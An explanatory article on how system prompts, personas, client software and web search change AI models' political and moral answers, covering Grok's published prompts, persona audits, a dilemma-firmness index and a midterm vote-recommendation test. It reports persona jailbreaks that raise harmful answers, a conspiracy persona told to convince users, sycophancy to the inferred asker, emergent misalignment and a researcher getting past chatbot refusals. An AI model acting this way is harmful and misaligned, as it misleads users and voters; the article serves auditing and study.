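xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after the May incident. xAI keeps them in a public GitHub repository called grok-prompts, with separate files for the chat assistant and for the bot that replies on X. The distinction matters for anyone who tries to reproduce an answer. On July 11, 2025, Grok 4's prompt still allowed politically incorrect claims, although xAI had removed that permission from Grok 3's after the antisemitic posts.

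Two months after xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts, its account of those posts showed that the published files differed from the prompts in use. Willison attributed the mismatch to xAI updating the repository by hand, and recommended that the files update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. xAI documented some later edits promptly, including the mid-July edits about Musk's opinions and Grok's surname.

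Grok's website also exposed other prompts by accident, according to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*. These were the instructions for characters such as a therapist, a romantic companion and a conspiracy theorist. The conspiracy theorist was instructed to convince users of ideas such as a secret global cabal. Testing Grok's political answers under the ordinary chat prompt would have revealed little about what that character tells people.

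The repository was still public in 2026. A third-party listing, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, describes it as a year old and lists templates for the main chat assistant, for summaries of search results and for a feature that explains posts on X. It is unclear whether xAI has kept the files current through December 2026.

In principle, an outsider could check whether the public Grok runs on its published prompt with the test that Kröger and Barkett used, which other researchers had developed for this kind of check. The checker would put the same questions to the public Grok and to the same model through the API, with the published prompt supplied, and compare the answers. A mismatch would be hard to interpret, because a difference in search results, filters or decoding settings could also cause it. A match would be stronger evidence, but only for the kinds of question asked. The prompt lines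 that xAI blamed in July 2025 caused harm in hostile threads on X, so five polite questions about politics could easily have missed their effects.

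## Twelve political personas given to seven models

xAI edited a few lines of one product's prompt at a time. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, tried much stronger instructions on seven commercial models. They replaced the system prompt with a portrait of a committed believer, such as a revolutionary leftist or a hardline authoritarian, and measured how far each model's answers to a political questionnaire moved.

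Bućan and colleagues review earlier persona experiments, which had mixed results. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found that models' opinions were closest to those of liberal, well-educated and well-paid people, and that asking a model to answer as a member of another group did little to correct this. In 2025, Bernardelle and colleagues found that giving models invented biographies shifted their political scores. Larger models shifted further, and the shifts were stronger towards the authoritarian right than towards the libertarian left. Batzner and colleagues had six commercial models play the leaders of German parliamentary groups, and the models' answers moved towards each party's positions.

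### How far the personas moved each model

The twelve personas covered four directions (economic left, economic right, socially libertarian and socially authoritarian), each at three strengths from moderate to radical. They were 70 to 250 words long and written in the second person, with phrases such as "You believe". The hardline authoritarian text began with "Order sanctified, control as salvation". A thirteenth condition had no persona.

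Between May 19 and 21, 2026, each model answered the 70 items of the 8 Values quiz ten times in each condition at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 63,700 answers. Each item had five possible answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, with a neutral midpoint. The quiz converts a model's answers into scores from 0 to 100 on four axes, and Bućan and colleagues focus on two. On the economic axis, 100 is the far left, and on the society axis, 0 is the most traditional position and 100 the most progressive.

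Their main measure, *dispersion*, is the average distance between a model's position with a persona and its position without one:

D = (1/12) Σ_c √[(e_c − e_0)² + (s_c − s_0)²]

Here e_c and s_c are the model's average economic and society scores under persona c, e_0 and s_0 are its scores with no persona, and the sum runs over the twelve personas. A persona that moved a model from 60 to 20 on the economic axis and from 65 to 35 on the society axis would produce a shift of 50 points.

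Dispersion ranged from 24.0 points for DeepSeek v3.1 to 33.3 for Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview. The confidence intervals of neighbouring models overlap heavily, so the exact order means little, but every model shifted substantially across personas.

Bućan and colleagues then calculated how much of the variance in the scores (their spread around the mean) came from the personas and how much from the models. The persona accounted for 88 percent of the variance on the economic axis and 93 percent on the society axis, while the model accounted for 2.5 and 0.7 percent, respectively. Another 8.4 and 5.1 percent came from *interaction*, meaning that the same persona moved some models more than others. Differences between repeated runs accounted for the remaining 1 percent or so on each axis.

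With no persona, Qwen3.6 Max Preview gave the neutral answer to 81.6 percent of items, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 6.4 percent. Much of Qwen's distance therefore comes from taking a side where it had been neutral, while Gemini more often switched from one opinion to another.

### Why the shares depend on the conditions chosen

Sakhawat and colleagues used the same 70 items and the same temperature as Bućan but got what looks like the opposite result. On the economic axis of 8 Values, model identity explained 98.1 percent of the variance in their data, compared with 2.5 percent in Bućan's.

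Sakhawat and colleagues assigned no persona and changed only the phrase before each statement, using ten near-synonyms such as "What is your view on the following proposition" and "How do you perceive the following proposition". Bućan and colleagues instead changed the persona and kept the wording of the questions fixed.

A small example reproduces both results. Suppose two models have baseline scores of 40 and 44, and two prompts shift each model by d points, one prompt up and the other down. Each baseline lies 2 points from their mean of 42, so the prompt's share of the variance is

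d² / (d² + 2²)

| Shift from baseline | Scores of the two models | Share due to prompt | Share due to model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 10 and 70; 14 and 74 | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 2 points | 38 and 42; 42 and 46 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 points | 39.75 and 40.25; 43.75 and 44.25 | 1.5% | 98.5% |

The models are the same in every row and always 4 points apart, so both percentages depend on the choice of personas as well as on the models. A researcher will find that the model hardly matters if the personas are radical, but that it is almost all that matters if they are synonyms.

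Bućan and colleagues accept that the persona's share of the variance is high partly because they chose personas to span the political range. They argue that the low share for model identity is not a result of their design, since a model that resisted the personas would have raised it. The example gives reason to doubt this. If the model at 44 ignored both 30-point prompts and stayed at 44, model identity would still account for less than 1 percent of the variance, and interaction would account for nearly half. The modest interaction they measured and the dispersion scores are better evidence that no model resisted the personas.

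Differences between models also look larger in points than in shares of variance. Sakhawat and colleagues separately gave 26 models the same quiz with no persona, and the economic scores ranged from 48 for Grok 4 to 76 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This 28-point gap is about as large as the average shift a persona produced in Bućan's experiment. A deployer who adds no political instructions would still face this gap when choosing a model.

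### Asymmetry, saturation and hard-to-reach positions

The strongest right-wing persona moved the models 52 points on average, and the strongest left-wing persona moved them 38. The hardline authoritarian persona moved them 49 points, and the radical libertarian one moved them 26. These differences alone don't show that models are more susceptible to right-wing or authoritarian personas.

On the economic axis, most of this difference comes from where the models started. Six of the seven began on the left, so they had more room to move right. But the models ended closer to the extreme that the persona called for when the persona was left-wing. They were an average of 7.9 points from the extreme under the left-wing persona and 11.5 under the right-wing one.

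The models' starting point explains less of the difference between the authoritarian and libertarian personas. On the quiz's government axis, where 100 is full liberty, the average baseline was about 56. The authoritarian persona lowered the average to about 6, which is 89 percent of the way to the end of the scale. The libertarian persona raised it by 29 points, only about two thirds of the way to the other end. Because every model moved in the requested direction, Bućan and colleagues read this as a difference in how far the models moved rather than in whether they complied. But the baselines don't account for the models coming closer to the authoritarian extreme.

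Stronger wording did not always produce a larger shift. Five of the seven models scored less far left under the radical left-wing persona than under the middle-strength version. Neutral answers fell from 37.9 percent with no persona to 1.9 percent under the radical one, so hedging does not explain the result. Safety training that resists extremes could cause this *saturation*, but so could the questionnaire. A revolutionary might reject a statement in favour of higher taxes because it leaves private ownership in place, and the questionnaire would score that answer as a move to the right.

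In two smaller experiments, Bućan and colleagues used personas that combined two political positions, such as left-wing economics and authoritarian government. Each experiment used four personas, one for each corner of a square formed by two axes. The share of the square enclosed by a model's four average positions roughly indicates how much of the political map those prompts could reach.

| Model | Dispersion, twelve personas (points) | Area reached, economy and government | Area reached, economy and society |
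|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 33.3 | 30.9% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | 33.3 | 38.7% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 31.4 | 33.6% | 23.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.2 | 15.3% | 11.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 28.8 | 33.9% | 32.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 26.5 | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 24.0 | 14.5% | 10.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3 had almost the same dispersion, but Claude covered less than half as much of either square as Grok did. So how far a model moves under one set of personas is a poor predictor of how it will respond to another set.

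Nearly all the models came closer to the familiar combinations, left-wing progressive and right-wing traditional, than to left-wing traditional or right-wing progressive positions. The authoritarian right-wing persona also moved every model's society score to the traditional side, although its text took no position on that axis. Many 8 Values items count towards more than one axis, which could produce some of these results even if the models adopted every persona equally readily. Debevc and colleagues also had difficulty getting models to answer as left-wing authoritarians on the Political Compass, so the design of 8 Values is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

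### Refusals, prompt length and temperature

A test that allows only five answers could hide refusals. After one retry, only ten answers were missing from the main data, and six were refusals. Bućan and colleagues then gave DeepSeek v3.1, under three of the most extreme personas, explicit permission to refuse any item. It refused 5 of 420, or 1.2 percent.

They ran two more checks on DeepSeek. The stronger personas were somewhat longer, so they tested the effect of length with a 228-word persona of a reflective inquirer, which had no political content. It moved DeepSeek's position by 3.9 points, compared with an average of 37.8 for the four extreme political personas. They also reran the hardline authoritarian persona twice at a temperature of 0.1, and the shift was 41.2 points instead of 45.8.

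These checks make it unlikely that prompt length or sampling noise produced the main result, at least for DeepSeek. They are weaker evidence about refusals, because the personas shifted DeepSeek the least of the seven models, and the others might refuse more often when allowed to. The few refusals in the experiments with combined personas all came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it had no persona.

### Obedience or changed values

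A model that answers as a revolutionary leftist when told to is following instructions, just as an actor can play Macbeth well without becoming more willing to kill. On this view, the 88 percent measures obedience and is not evidence that a model's values are easy to change.

Bućan and colleagues reply that obedience predicts only that a model will move, not how far, whether it will move equally in all directions, or whether the movement will stop growing as the instruction gets stronger. They emphasize this saturation because a model that only mirrored its instructions should have moved further left under the most radical persona.

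The reply is a good defence of measuring these things, but it doesn't answer the objection. Actors have limits too, and a model could play a moderate socialist more convincingly than a revolutionary for reasons unrelated to any values of its own.

An experiment that varied the role itself supports the objection. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a completed moral questionnaire that endorsed or rejected a value, such as respect for authority, and then gave them the Political Compass test. In one version, the questionnaire described the model's own morals. In another, it described somebody else's, and the model had to predict that person's answers. In a third, the model played a political strategist choosing the answers most likely to appeal to a voter with those morals.

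When the morals were supposedly the models' own, endorsing respect for authority instead of rejecting it moved their positions by an average of 7.6 points. The shift was 8.6 points when they predicted another person's answers and 10.2 when they played the strategist. For six of the seven values tested, prediction produced a larger shift than supposedly holding the morals themselves. A model can evidently give the answers that go with a moral outlook without having adopted it, and a forced-choice quiz can't show whether it has.

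In *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, Peng, Yang and Lee (2024) test models without personas because people usually talk to a chatbot without assigning it an ideology. They also warn that simulated personas may introduce artificial framing effects. Testing without personas better shows what an ordinary user reads.

Models can also change their political answers without being told to adopt a persona. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave six leading models the same political questions and answer options, and varied only what the prompt said about the person asking. All six leaned left by default, but their answers depended partly on who the prompt said was asking. Role-play doesn't describe this well, because the prompt never asked for a different opinion.

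The objection doesn't affect Bućan's result as a finding about measured values, because whoever writes the system prompt can change the answers a lot. People who read Grok's replies on X got whatever slant the prompt had produced, whether or not the model was in some sense acting.

### What a persona changes inside a model

Bućan and colleagues had no access to the internals of the commercial models, but they propose a mechanism based on work with open ones. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. Kim, Evans and Schein examined the activations of three open models in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) and found that political perspectives lie along straight lines, with similar perspectives close together. Moving along such a line corresponds roughly to a gradual shift from liberal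 to conservative.

If a persona turns that dial, two of Bućan's results would make sense. The first is that the effect appeared to saturate, since turning the dial beyond the range the model learned in training might add nothing. The second is that the same persona largely changed the same answers in different companies' models, which may have learned similar dials from similar text. Under the hardline authoritarian persona, all seven models moved in the same direction on about three quarters of the items, and the average correlation between two models' shifts was 0.79. Shared training text or skill at following instructions could produce the same pattern, and Bućan and colleagues don't claim to have identified the cause.

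Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, found that a persona changes a model along more than one dimension. They told Llama 3.1 8B to "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" or as a conservative Republican, and recorded its activations for more than 9,000 common words. They built scales from pairs of opposites, such as good to bad and liberal to conservative, and calculated where each word fell on each scale.

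With no system prompt, a word's place on the liberal scale had almost no relation to its place on the good scale (a correlation of 0.02). Under the liberal persona, words nearer the liberal end tended to be nearer the good end (0.75). Under the conservative persona, words nearer the conservative end tended to be nearer the good end instead (0.79). Seven other open models, with 4 to 70 billion weights, changed in much the same way. The changes also resembled the differences between simple word models that Kozlowski and colleagues had trained separately on liberal and conservative texts.

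They then built *probes*, classifiers that read a judgement from a model's activations before it answers. They trained these without a persona, on uncontroversial examples such as lying to a supervisor about being sick. On similar examples, the probes stayed accurate under both the liberal and conservative personas, except for one truth probe whose accuracy fell from 97 to 88 percent under the conservative one. But on contested moral questions, for actions that conservatives would typically defend, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3 to 21 percent under the liberal persona and 67 to 97 percent under the conservative one, depending on the probe.

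So the persona alters the computation well before the model picks an answer. This counts against the idea that the model first forms its usual judgement and then translates it into the character's words. We still can't tell whether the model's values changed, because activations that represent what this character finds acceptable would give the same readings. Answers to ordinary questions stayed stable, which fits either interpretation, since liberals and conservatives agree that lying to a supervisor is wrong.

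### The default persona and harmful answers

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model without an assigned persona is also playing a character. Models first learn to continue text by anyone, and later training teaches them to speak as one helpful assistant. Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. They then subtracted the average over all the roles from the average for the default assistant, which gave them a direction they could use to measure how close a model is to its usual character.

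This direction is not political, so it may help explain how fully a model takes on a persona, but not whether its answers then go left or right. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B to be an economist and asked where it came from, it still named its developer. After they pushed its activations away from the assistant, it responded to the same prompt by describing itself as an economist born in São Paulo.

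Personas unlike the default assistant can make models much less likely to refuse harmful requests. Lu and colleagues combined harmful questions with personas likely to go along with them, such as an eco-extremist who promotes violence. The three models gave harmful answers to between 65 and 89 percent of these prompts, compared with between 0.5 and 4.5 percent when they got the questions alone. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B played an author who favoured the subjugation of women. When asked how to design institutions around women's supposed limitations, it recommended restricting women in politics to advisory roles.

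People write these jailbreaks to defeat refusals, so ordinary personas should do less damage. In a broader test with all 275 roles, Qwen 3 32B tended to give more harmful answers the further a role took it from the assistant. The correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52) because the content of the role also matters. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

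Lu and colleagues also tested a remedy that leaves the system prompt alone. While the model runs, software adjusts its activations h by the rule

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

v is the assistant direction, h·v measures how far the activations lie along it, and τ is a minimum set in advance. The rule changes the activations only when h·v falls below τ, and then it adds back the shortfall. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on four tests of ability. Only someone who runs the model can use this method. None of the three models was a frontier or reasoning model, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on the leading products.

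The effect of a persona also depends on the model's weights. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had four models answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as 100 different characters, before and after fine-tuning on insecure computer code, which is known to cause harmful behaviour well outside programming. With the same persona prompts, the differences between the characters' average ratings grew by 37 to 112 percent after fine-tuning. In GPT-4o, the share of ratings at the ends of the scale rose from 19 to 73 percent. Training on secure code raised it to 48 percent, so the harmful content accounts for only part of the increase. Each character's answers also became less consistent when the questions were repeated. A deployer who had tested a persona before fine-tuning a model could not rely on the result afterwards.

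A persona can also wear off during a conversation. In one of Lu's examples, Qwen 3 32B played an information broker who helped with insider trading. At first the model gave unethical advice whenever asked. The user then asked several ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and the model's activations gradually returned to the default assistant's range. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the runs.

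## The same model reached through an API and through a company's own product

Bućan and colleagues wrote their personas themselves, so they knew what instructions each model had received. Someone who tests a model through a company's own product often doesn't, because the product adds instructions and tools the tester can't see. In 2026, one group of researchers found that Claude Opus 4.8 looked much less decided about value dilemmas when tested through Anthropic's coding tool than through the API. Another found that two models would name a candidate to vote for when asked through their APIs but declined to in the companies' chat apps.

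### An index of how firmly a model chooses

Won and colleagues gave their 18 forced-choice dilemmas to nine models from five developers in July 2026. They asked in Korean and required a single letter as the answer. For each dilemma they recorded P, the share of the 40 answers that chose a given side, and then combined the 18 shares into an *extremity index*:

E = (1/18) Σ 2 · |P_i − 0.5|

The index is 1 if a model always picks the same side of each dilemma, and 0 if it splits evenly on all of them. GPT-5.5 scored 0.95, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.34 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.06. An auditor could easily conclude that GPT-5.5 has firm preferences, Opus has mild ones and DeepSeek has almost none.

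The answers to one dilemma, which sets fairness against aggregate benefit, show why that conclusion would be wrong. The fair option was labeled A in half of the 40 runs and B in the other half. Opus answered B every time, so it chose fairness in exactly half the runs. Its P was therefore 0.50, as it would be for an evenly balanced model, and the dilemma added nothing to its index. Claude Fable 5 switched letters when the labels switched and chose fairness 93 percent of the time, so the same dilemma counted as 2 × 0.43 = 0.86 in its average.

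Won and colleagues call this failure *position-lock* and count a dilemma as locked if the model most often picks the same letter under both label orders. Opus was locked on 11 of the 18 dilemmas. Its index was 0.17 on those and 0.62 on the other seven, so the overall figure of 0.34 describes neither group well. DeepSeek was locked on all 18 and answered B 95 percent of the time.

A locked dilemma adds little or nothing to the index, so a model locked on a fraction L of the dilemmas can score at most about 1 − L. For Opus that ceiling is 0.39, not far above its actual score. Across the nine models, the index and the locked fraction correlated at −0.986. Won and colleagues treat this correlation as a consequence of the arithmetic rather than a discovery about the models, but it means a low index can't be interpreted without the locked fraction.

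The locked fraction needs a baseline too, because an undecided model will sometimes favour the same letter twice by luck. In 20 coin flips, the chance of more heads than tails is 0.412, and the chance of more tails than heads is the same. The chance that two sets of 20 flips have the same majority is therefore

0.412² + 0.412² = 0.339

A model that was undecided about everything would appear locked on about six of the 18 dilemmas. DeepSeek appeared locked on all 18 and Opus on 11, which are both clearly higher. Claude Sonnet 5 appeared locked on nine, which could be chance.

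### Three ways of reaching Claude Opus 4.8

Opus got its low score through Claude Code, a coding agent that Anthropic's subscribers can run from a command line. Claude Code has its own system prompt, which Anthropic can change with each version. Won and colleagues repeated the test through the raw API without adding a system prompt, and again through the API with reasoning on at maximum effort. The table gives the extremity index for each condition, with the locked fraction in brackets.

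| Model | Client used at first | Raw API | API with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 (0.61) | 0.66 (0.39) | 0.64 (0.22) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 (0.50) | 0.79 (0.28) | 0.67 (0.17) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 (0.06) | 0.85 (0.11) | 0.76 (0.06) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 (1.00) | no answer | 0.63 (0.22) |

Haiku could not use the same reasoning setting as the other Claude models, so its last figure comes from a mode with a fixed reasoning budget. DeepSeek's model returned empty answers when it had no room to reason.

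Opus's index was nearly twice as high through the raw API as through Claude Code. In one passage, Won and colleagues attribute the low Claude Code score to the client suppressing Opus's reasoning. Their comparison doesn't support this, because reasoning was also off in the raw API condition, as they acknowledge elsewhere. Something else about the client must have caused most of the difference.

Turning reasoning on then barely changed Opus's index, while the number of locked dilemmas fell from seven to four. That drop is weak evidence of an effect, because an undecided model would appear locked on six and Opus rarely reasoned even at maximum effort. DeepSeek changed far more, but its client and reasoning setting changed together, so the test can't separate their effects.

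A later experiment with Claude Opus 5 varied only the reasoning effort. As the effort rose from low to maximum, the model went from reasoning on none of the prompts to reasoning on 22 percent of them. Its index stayed between 0.93 and 0.96, and it was never locked on more than one dilemma. At least for that model, asked in English, the effort setting made no visible difference to how firmly it chose.

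The route also changed whether Opus would answer. It refused none of the 720 forced choices through Claude Code, but 74 of them (10.3 percent) through the raw API, on the grounds that a single letter would distort a judgement that depended on the situation, or that it was not entitled to decide.

A program that extracts answers too loosely can also record such objections as choices. Won and colleagues at first used one that fell back on any A or B it could find in a reply. On one dilemma, Haiku declined or hedged in 26 of 40 answers, with sentences such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B", and the program took a letter from the text as its answer. Haiku therefore appeared locked into one choice on a dilemma it had mostly refused to answer. The researchers then changed the rule to count a reply only if it begins with A or B.

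### Adding a system prompt to the raw API

To test whether a system prompt could produce such changes, Won and colleagues wrote one in the style that coding agents use and added it to raw API requests. Across the 18 dilemmas, the prompt changed P by an average of 0.170 for Opus and 0.126 for Sonnet. In the same session, Opus refused 85 of 720 choices without the prompt and none with it. Sonnet refused none without the prompt.

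Two runs of an unchanged test would also differ a little. With 40 answers per dilemma, the average difference would be about 0.09 for a model that was undecided on everything, and smaller for one with clear preferences. The shifts in Opus and Sonnet are larger than that, so an ordinary system prompt with no political or moral viewpoint probably changed which sides the models chose.

The added prompt changed Opus's answers through the API, but it did not bring them closer to its answers through Claude Code. The average distance between the two sets of answers was 0.309 without the prompt and 0.336 with it. Won and colleagues attribute the original gap to Claude Code's own prompt, which is proprietary and which they did not reconstruct. That is plausible, but Claude Code could also differ from the raw API in the tools it describes to the model or in how it formats the conversation. Sending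 Claude Code's exact prompt through the API would test their explanation directly.

The gap between the two routes varied a lot by company. The next table compares each model's answers through its usual client and through the raw API. For OpenAI's models, the usual client signed in with an OpenAI account.

| Model | Average change in P | Dilemmas on which the preferred side reversed |
|---|---|---|
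| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.309 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.258 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.224 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.168 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.051 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.008 | 0 |

P can change without the model switching sides. If a model is evenly split on a dilemma, with P at 0.50, and then chooses one option 90 percent of the time, P moves by 0.40, but the model has not abandoned an earlier preference. All of Sonnet's shift was of this kind, as was part of Opus's, but Opus also reversed its preferred side on four dilemmas.

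The choice of client can affect OpenAI's models, although their figures suggest otherwise. When Won and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 through another program, a general-purpose agent client, its answers shifted by 0.25 and it reversed on three dilemmas. The difference between companies in the table may therefore come from the particular clients rather than from how the companies trained their models.

Through the usual clients, GPT-5.5's index was 0.61 higher than Opus's. Through the raw API the gap was 0.30, so about half of the apparent difference between the two models depended on how they were accessed. Testers who compare companies by using whichever access route is most convenient for each will mix differences between the models with differences between the routes.

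### Why no route gives the true reading

Even with reasoning on, a model's answers change with conditions unrelated to the dilemmas, so Won and colleagues don't treat those answers as the model's true values.

Language is one such condition. Won and colleagues translated the items into English and repeated the test on eight models, leaving out DeepSeek. The average change in P ranged from 0.15 for Grok-3 and Sonnet to 0.26 for GPT-5.4, and every model reversed its preferred side on at least two dilemmas. These shifts are about as large as those between clients. In a brief check on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3, changing the temperature left both models' indices unchanged to two decimal places.

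A model with reasoning turned on doesn't reason on every prompt, and how often it does can vary with the language. Someone who considers the answers with reasoning to be the real ones would therefore still have to specify a language. With the same setting, Opus 4.8 reasoned on 150 of 717 prompts in Korean and 562 of 720 in English. Opus 5 showed the opposite pattern, reasoning on 492 of 720 prompts in Korean and 157 of 720 in English, although its two tests also requested reasoning differently.

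Some comparisons held up better. Haiku chose more firmly than Opus through Claude Code, through the raw API and with reasoning on. GPT-5.5 and Grok-3 preferred opposite sides on ten of the 18 dilemmas, even when Won and colleagues ignored preferences within 0.1 of an even split. Position-lock is unlikely to produce such a disagreement, because a locked model's preferences are close to an even split.

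### Forced picks in 479 election races

Won and colleagues deliberately used harmless dilemmas. But in October 2026, two weeks before the US midterm elections, Convovo, a research and design studio led by Cornell University professor Tapan Parikh, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for. Developers have strong reasons to keep their products neutral on that question.

*AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report based on Convovo's published data and code, reports that Convovo sent its questions through the companies' APIs on October 21, with each company's own web search switched on. Each question named a race, such as a state's Senate election, but not the candidates, so the model had to find out who was running. The main sample had 479 races for Congress and for governor, and each model answered three times per race.

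The prompt left little room for neutrality. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which recounts a TechCrunch article from October 24, quotes its last lines as "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding."

The table shows what the 1,437 answers from each model contained, calculated from the counts that 林 gives.

| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
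|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refusal | 313 | 375 |
| Anything else, such as an independent | 13 | 24 |

Most reports gave the result as 97 percent Democratic for GPT and 92 percent Republican for Grok, counting only answers that picked one of the two major parties. As shares of all answers, the figures are 75 and 66 percent, because both models refused more than a fifth of the time despite the instruction not to hedge. The models clearly leaned in opposite directions by either measure, and they agreed in fewer than one race in ten.

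Local opinion doesn't explain the models' choices. According to Bot Mutiny, GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. Grok was more likely to recommend the Democrat when the Republican faced a controversy, such as a sexual harassment claim.

### What web search adds to the answer

When web search is on, the pages a model finds become part of the text it answers from. Those pages depend on the model's search terms, the search provider's ranking of results, and any agreements the company has with particular publishers.

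Search is almost essential for a model answering questions about an election. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) point out in *Inside AI's election news diet* that training ends well before polling day, so the model has to get any current information about a race from pages it finds.

The two models in Convovo's test drew on different sources. Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent of answers, the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23 percent and posts on X in 41 percent, alongside nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia and on the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, which all have content deals with OpenAI. GPT was also more likely to look up candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok focused on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT sometimes searched for the Democrat but not the Republican.

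The sources a model reads may depend on the question. When Miyazaki and Thompson traced what five models read to answer voters' questions about the 2026 Senate races, Grok favoured The New York Times. Convovo demanded a single name, which may have led Grok to voter guides, since these recommend candidates, whereas a question about a candidate's record would lead to news reports.

At TechCrunch's request, Parikh repeated 30 of the races with search off and the candidates' names supplied. GPT picked 24 Democrats and one Republican and declined to choose in the other five. Grok declined in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. Convovo then extended the test to all 479 races. 林 reports that Grok refused all three times in 441 of them, and GPT did so in 43.

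That is a very large effect on Grok's willingness to answer. With search on, Grok refused 375 times, enough for at most 125 races with three refusals each. The equivalent maximum for GPT was 104, so GPT did not become less willing to choose.

Parikh concluded that GPT's decision is mostly "in the weights", while for Grok "it really is the search pattern" that determines the answer. The conclusion about GPT is reasonable, since GPT leaned about as strongly when it had no web pages to read. A hidden instruction on OpenAI's servers could produce the same result, but the published accounts contain no evidence of one.

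The conclusion about Grok is stronger than the test supports. A model that refuses 27 times out of 30 has given almost no evidence about which party it would prefer. If it chose by coin flip, its three answers would all be Democrats one time in eight. Grok's weights could contain a Republican leaning that appears only when it has enough material to be willing to answer. The weights also influence the search pattern, because Grok decides what to search for. Parikh also suspects that both models were searching to justify leanings they already had, which fits poorly with the idea that search determined Grok's answer.

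The test changed the question's wording as well as the search setting. As 林 notes, Convovo's main question gave only the name of the race, while this version listed the candidates and their parties. Listing the parties might make the request look more like one for a political endorsement and so prompt a refusal. Convovo also ran the original wording with search off, which is the better comparison for isolating the effect of search.

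A researcher could separate the explanations more cleanly by saving the pages each model found, switching search off, and pasting each model's pages into the other's prompt. If Grok then recommended Democrats, the sources would have determined its choice, whereas if it still recommended Republicans, the leaning would have to come from its weights or from instructions the researcher couldn't see.

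### The extra text in Grok's requests

Bot Mutiny reports that every request Convovo sent to Grok contained about 1,240 more input tokens than the researchers had written. The researchers could not read or remove these extra tokens, which Parikh called potentially "hidden instructions".

At 1,240 tokens, the text would be several times the length of the longest persona that Bućan and colleagues used, which is enough room for political guidance or for a description of the search tool and its rules, which a developer has to give the model somehow. The token count alone doesn't show which it is. Political guidance is plausible because xAI changed Grok's political answers through the public chatbot's prompt in 2025, but Convovo did not find any such text in the API. SpaceXAI, as Grok's developer is now called, did not respond to TechCrunch in time for its article.

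Whatever the tokens contain, they are evidence that an API may not give access to a bare model. Convovo added no system prompt, and neither did Won and colleagues in their raw API condition, but the developer could still have put something in front of the question. Callers can sometimes detect such additions from the number of input tokens on the bill, as Convovo did, but they can't detect a filter or an altered decoding rule that way.

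### OpenAI's objection

Convovo also put its question to the ChatGPT and Grok apps, and both declined to recommend anyone. OpenAI's main defence was that "The API doesn't reflect the experience people have when they ask ChatGPT questions". The spokesperson who told TechCrunch this also said the prompt had explicitly demanded a recommendation.

Parikh replied that he later got past the apps' refusals with simple prompts, and that the recommendations largely matched those from the APIs. Partly for this reason, Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) describes OpenAI's position as incomplete but not wrong. If Parikh's results hold up, the apps have the same leaning as the APIs, but their refusals hide it. He doesn't say how many races he tried or how often the prompts worked, so his account is much weaker evidence than the 1,437 answers per model from the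 APIs.

Parikh also argued that the leaning could matter in less direct conversations, for instance when someone asks which issues are most important in an election. Convovo's test didn't measure this. A model could favour one party whenever it has to name a candidate and still describe the issues fairly, so a test would need to ask both kinds of question.

An audit of real ChatGPT accounts supports OpenAI fairly strongly on recommendations. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a preliminary report from Princeton University, covers 160 users in five states who asked ChatGPT the same election questions in the last four days before the vote. Two AI judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), an article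 for the broadcaster NPR, is less reassuring about chatbots in general, reporting that they have been recommending candidates and getting facts about voting wrong.

Neither Convovo nor OpenAI has explained publicly why the app declines. The cause could be ChatGPT's system prompt, a separate filter, different search behaviour or a different version of the model. Sending Convovo's question through the API with ChatGPT's system prompt would show whether the prompt alone is enough to make the model decline.

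The objection also applies only to people who use ChatGPT, not to customers of other companies that build products on the API. A newspaper that used GPT-6.1 Sol for a voter guide would start from something closer to what Convovo tested. It would probably add its own instructions, and its readers would be less likely to demand a single name, so Convovo's percentages don't predict how the guide would answer, though they are a reason to test it before an election.

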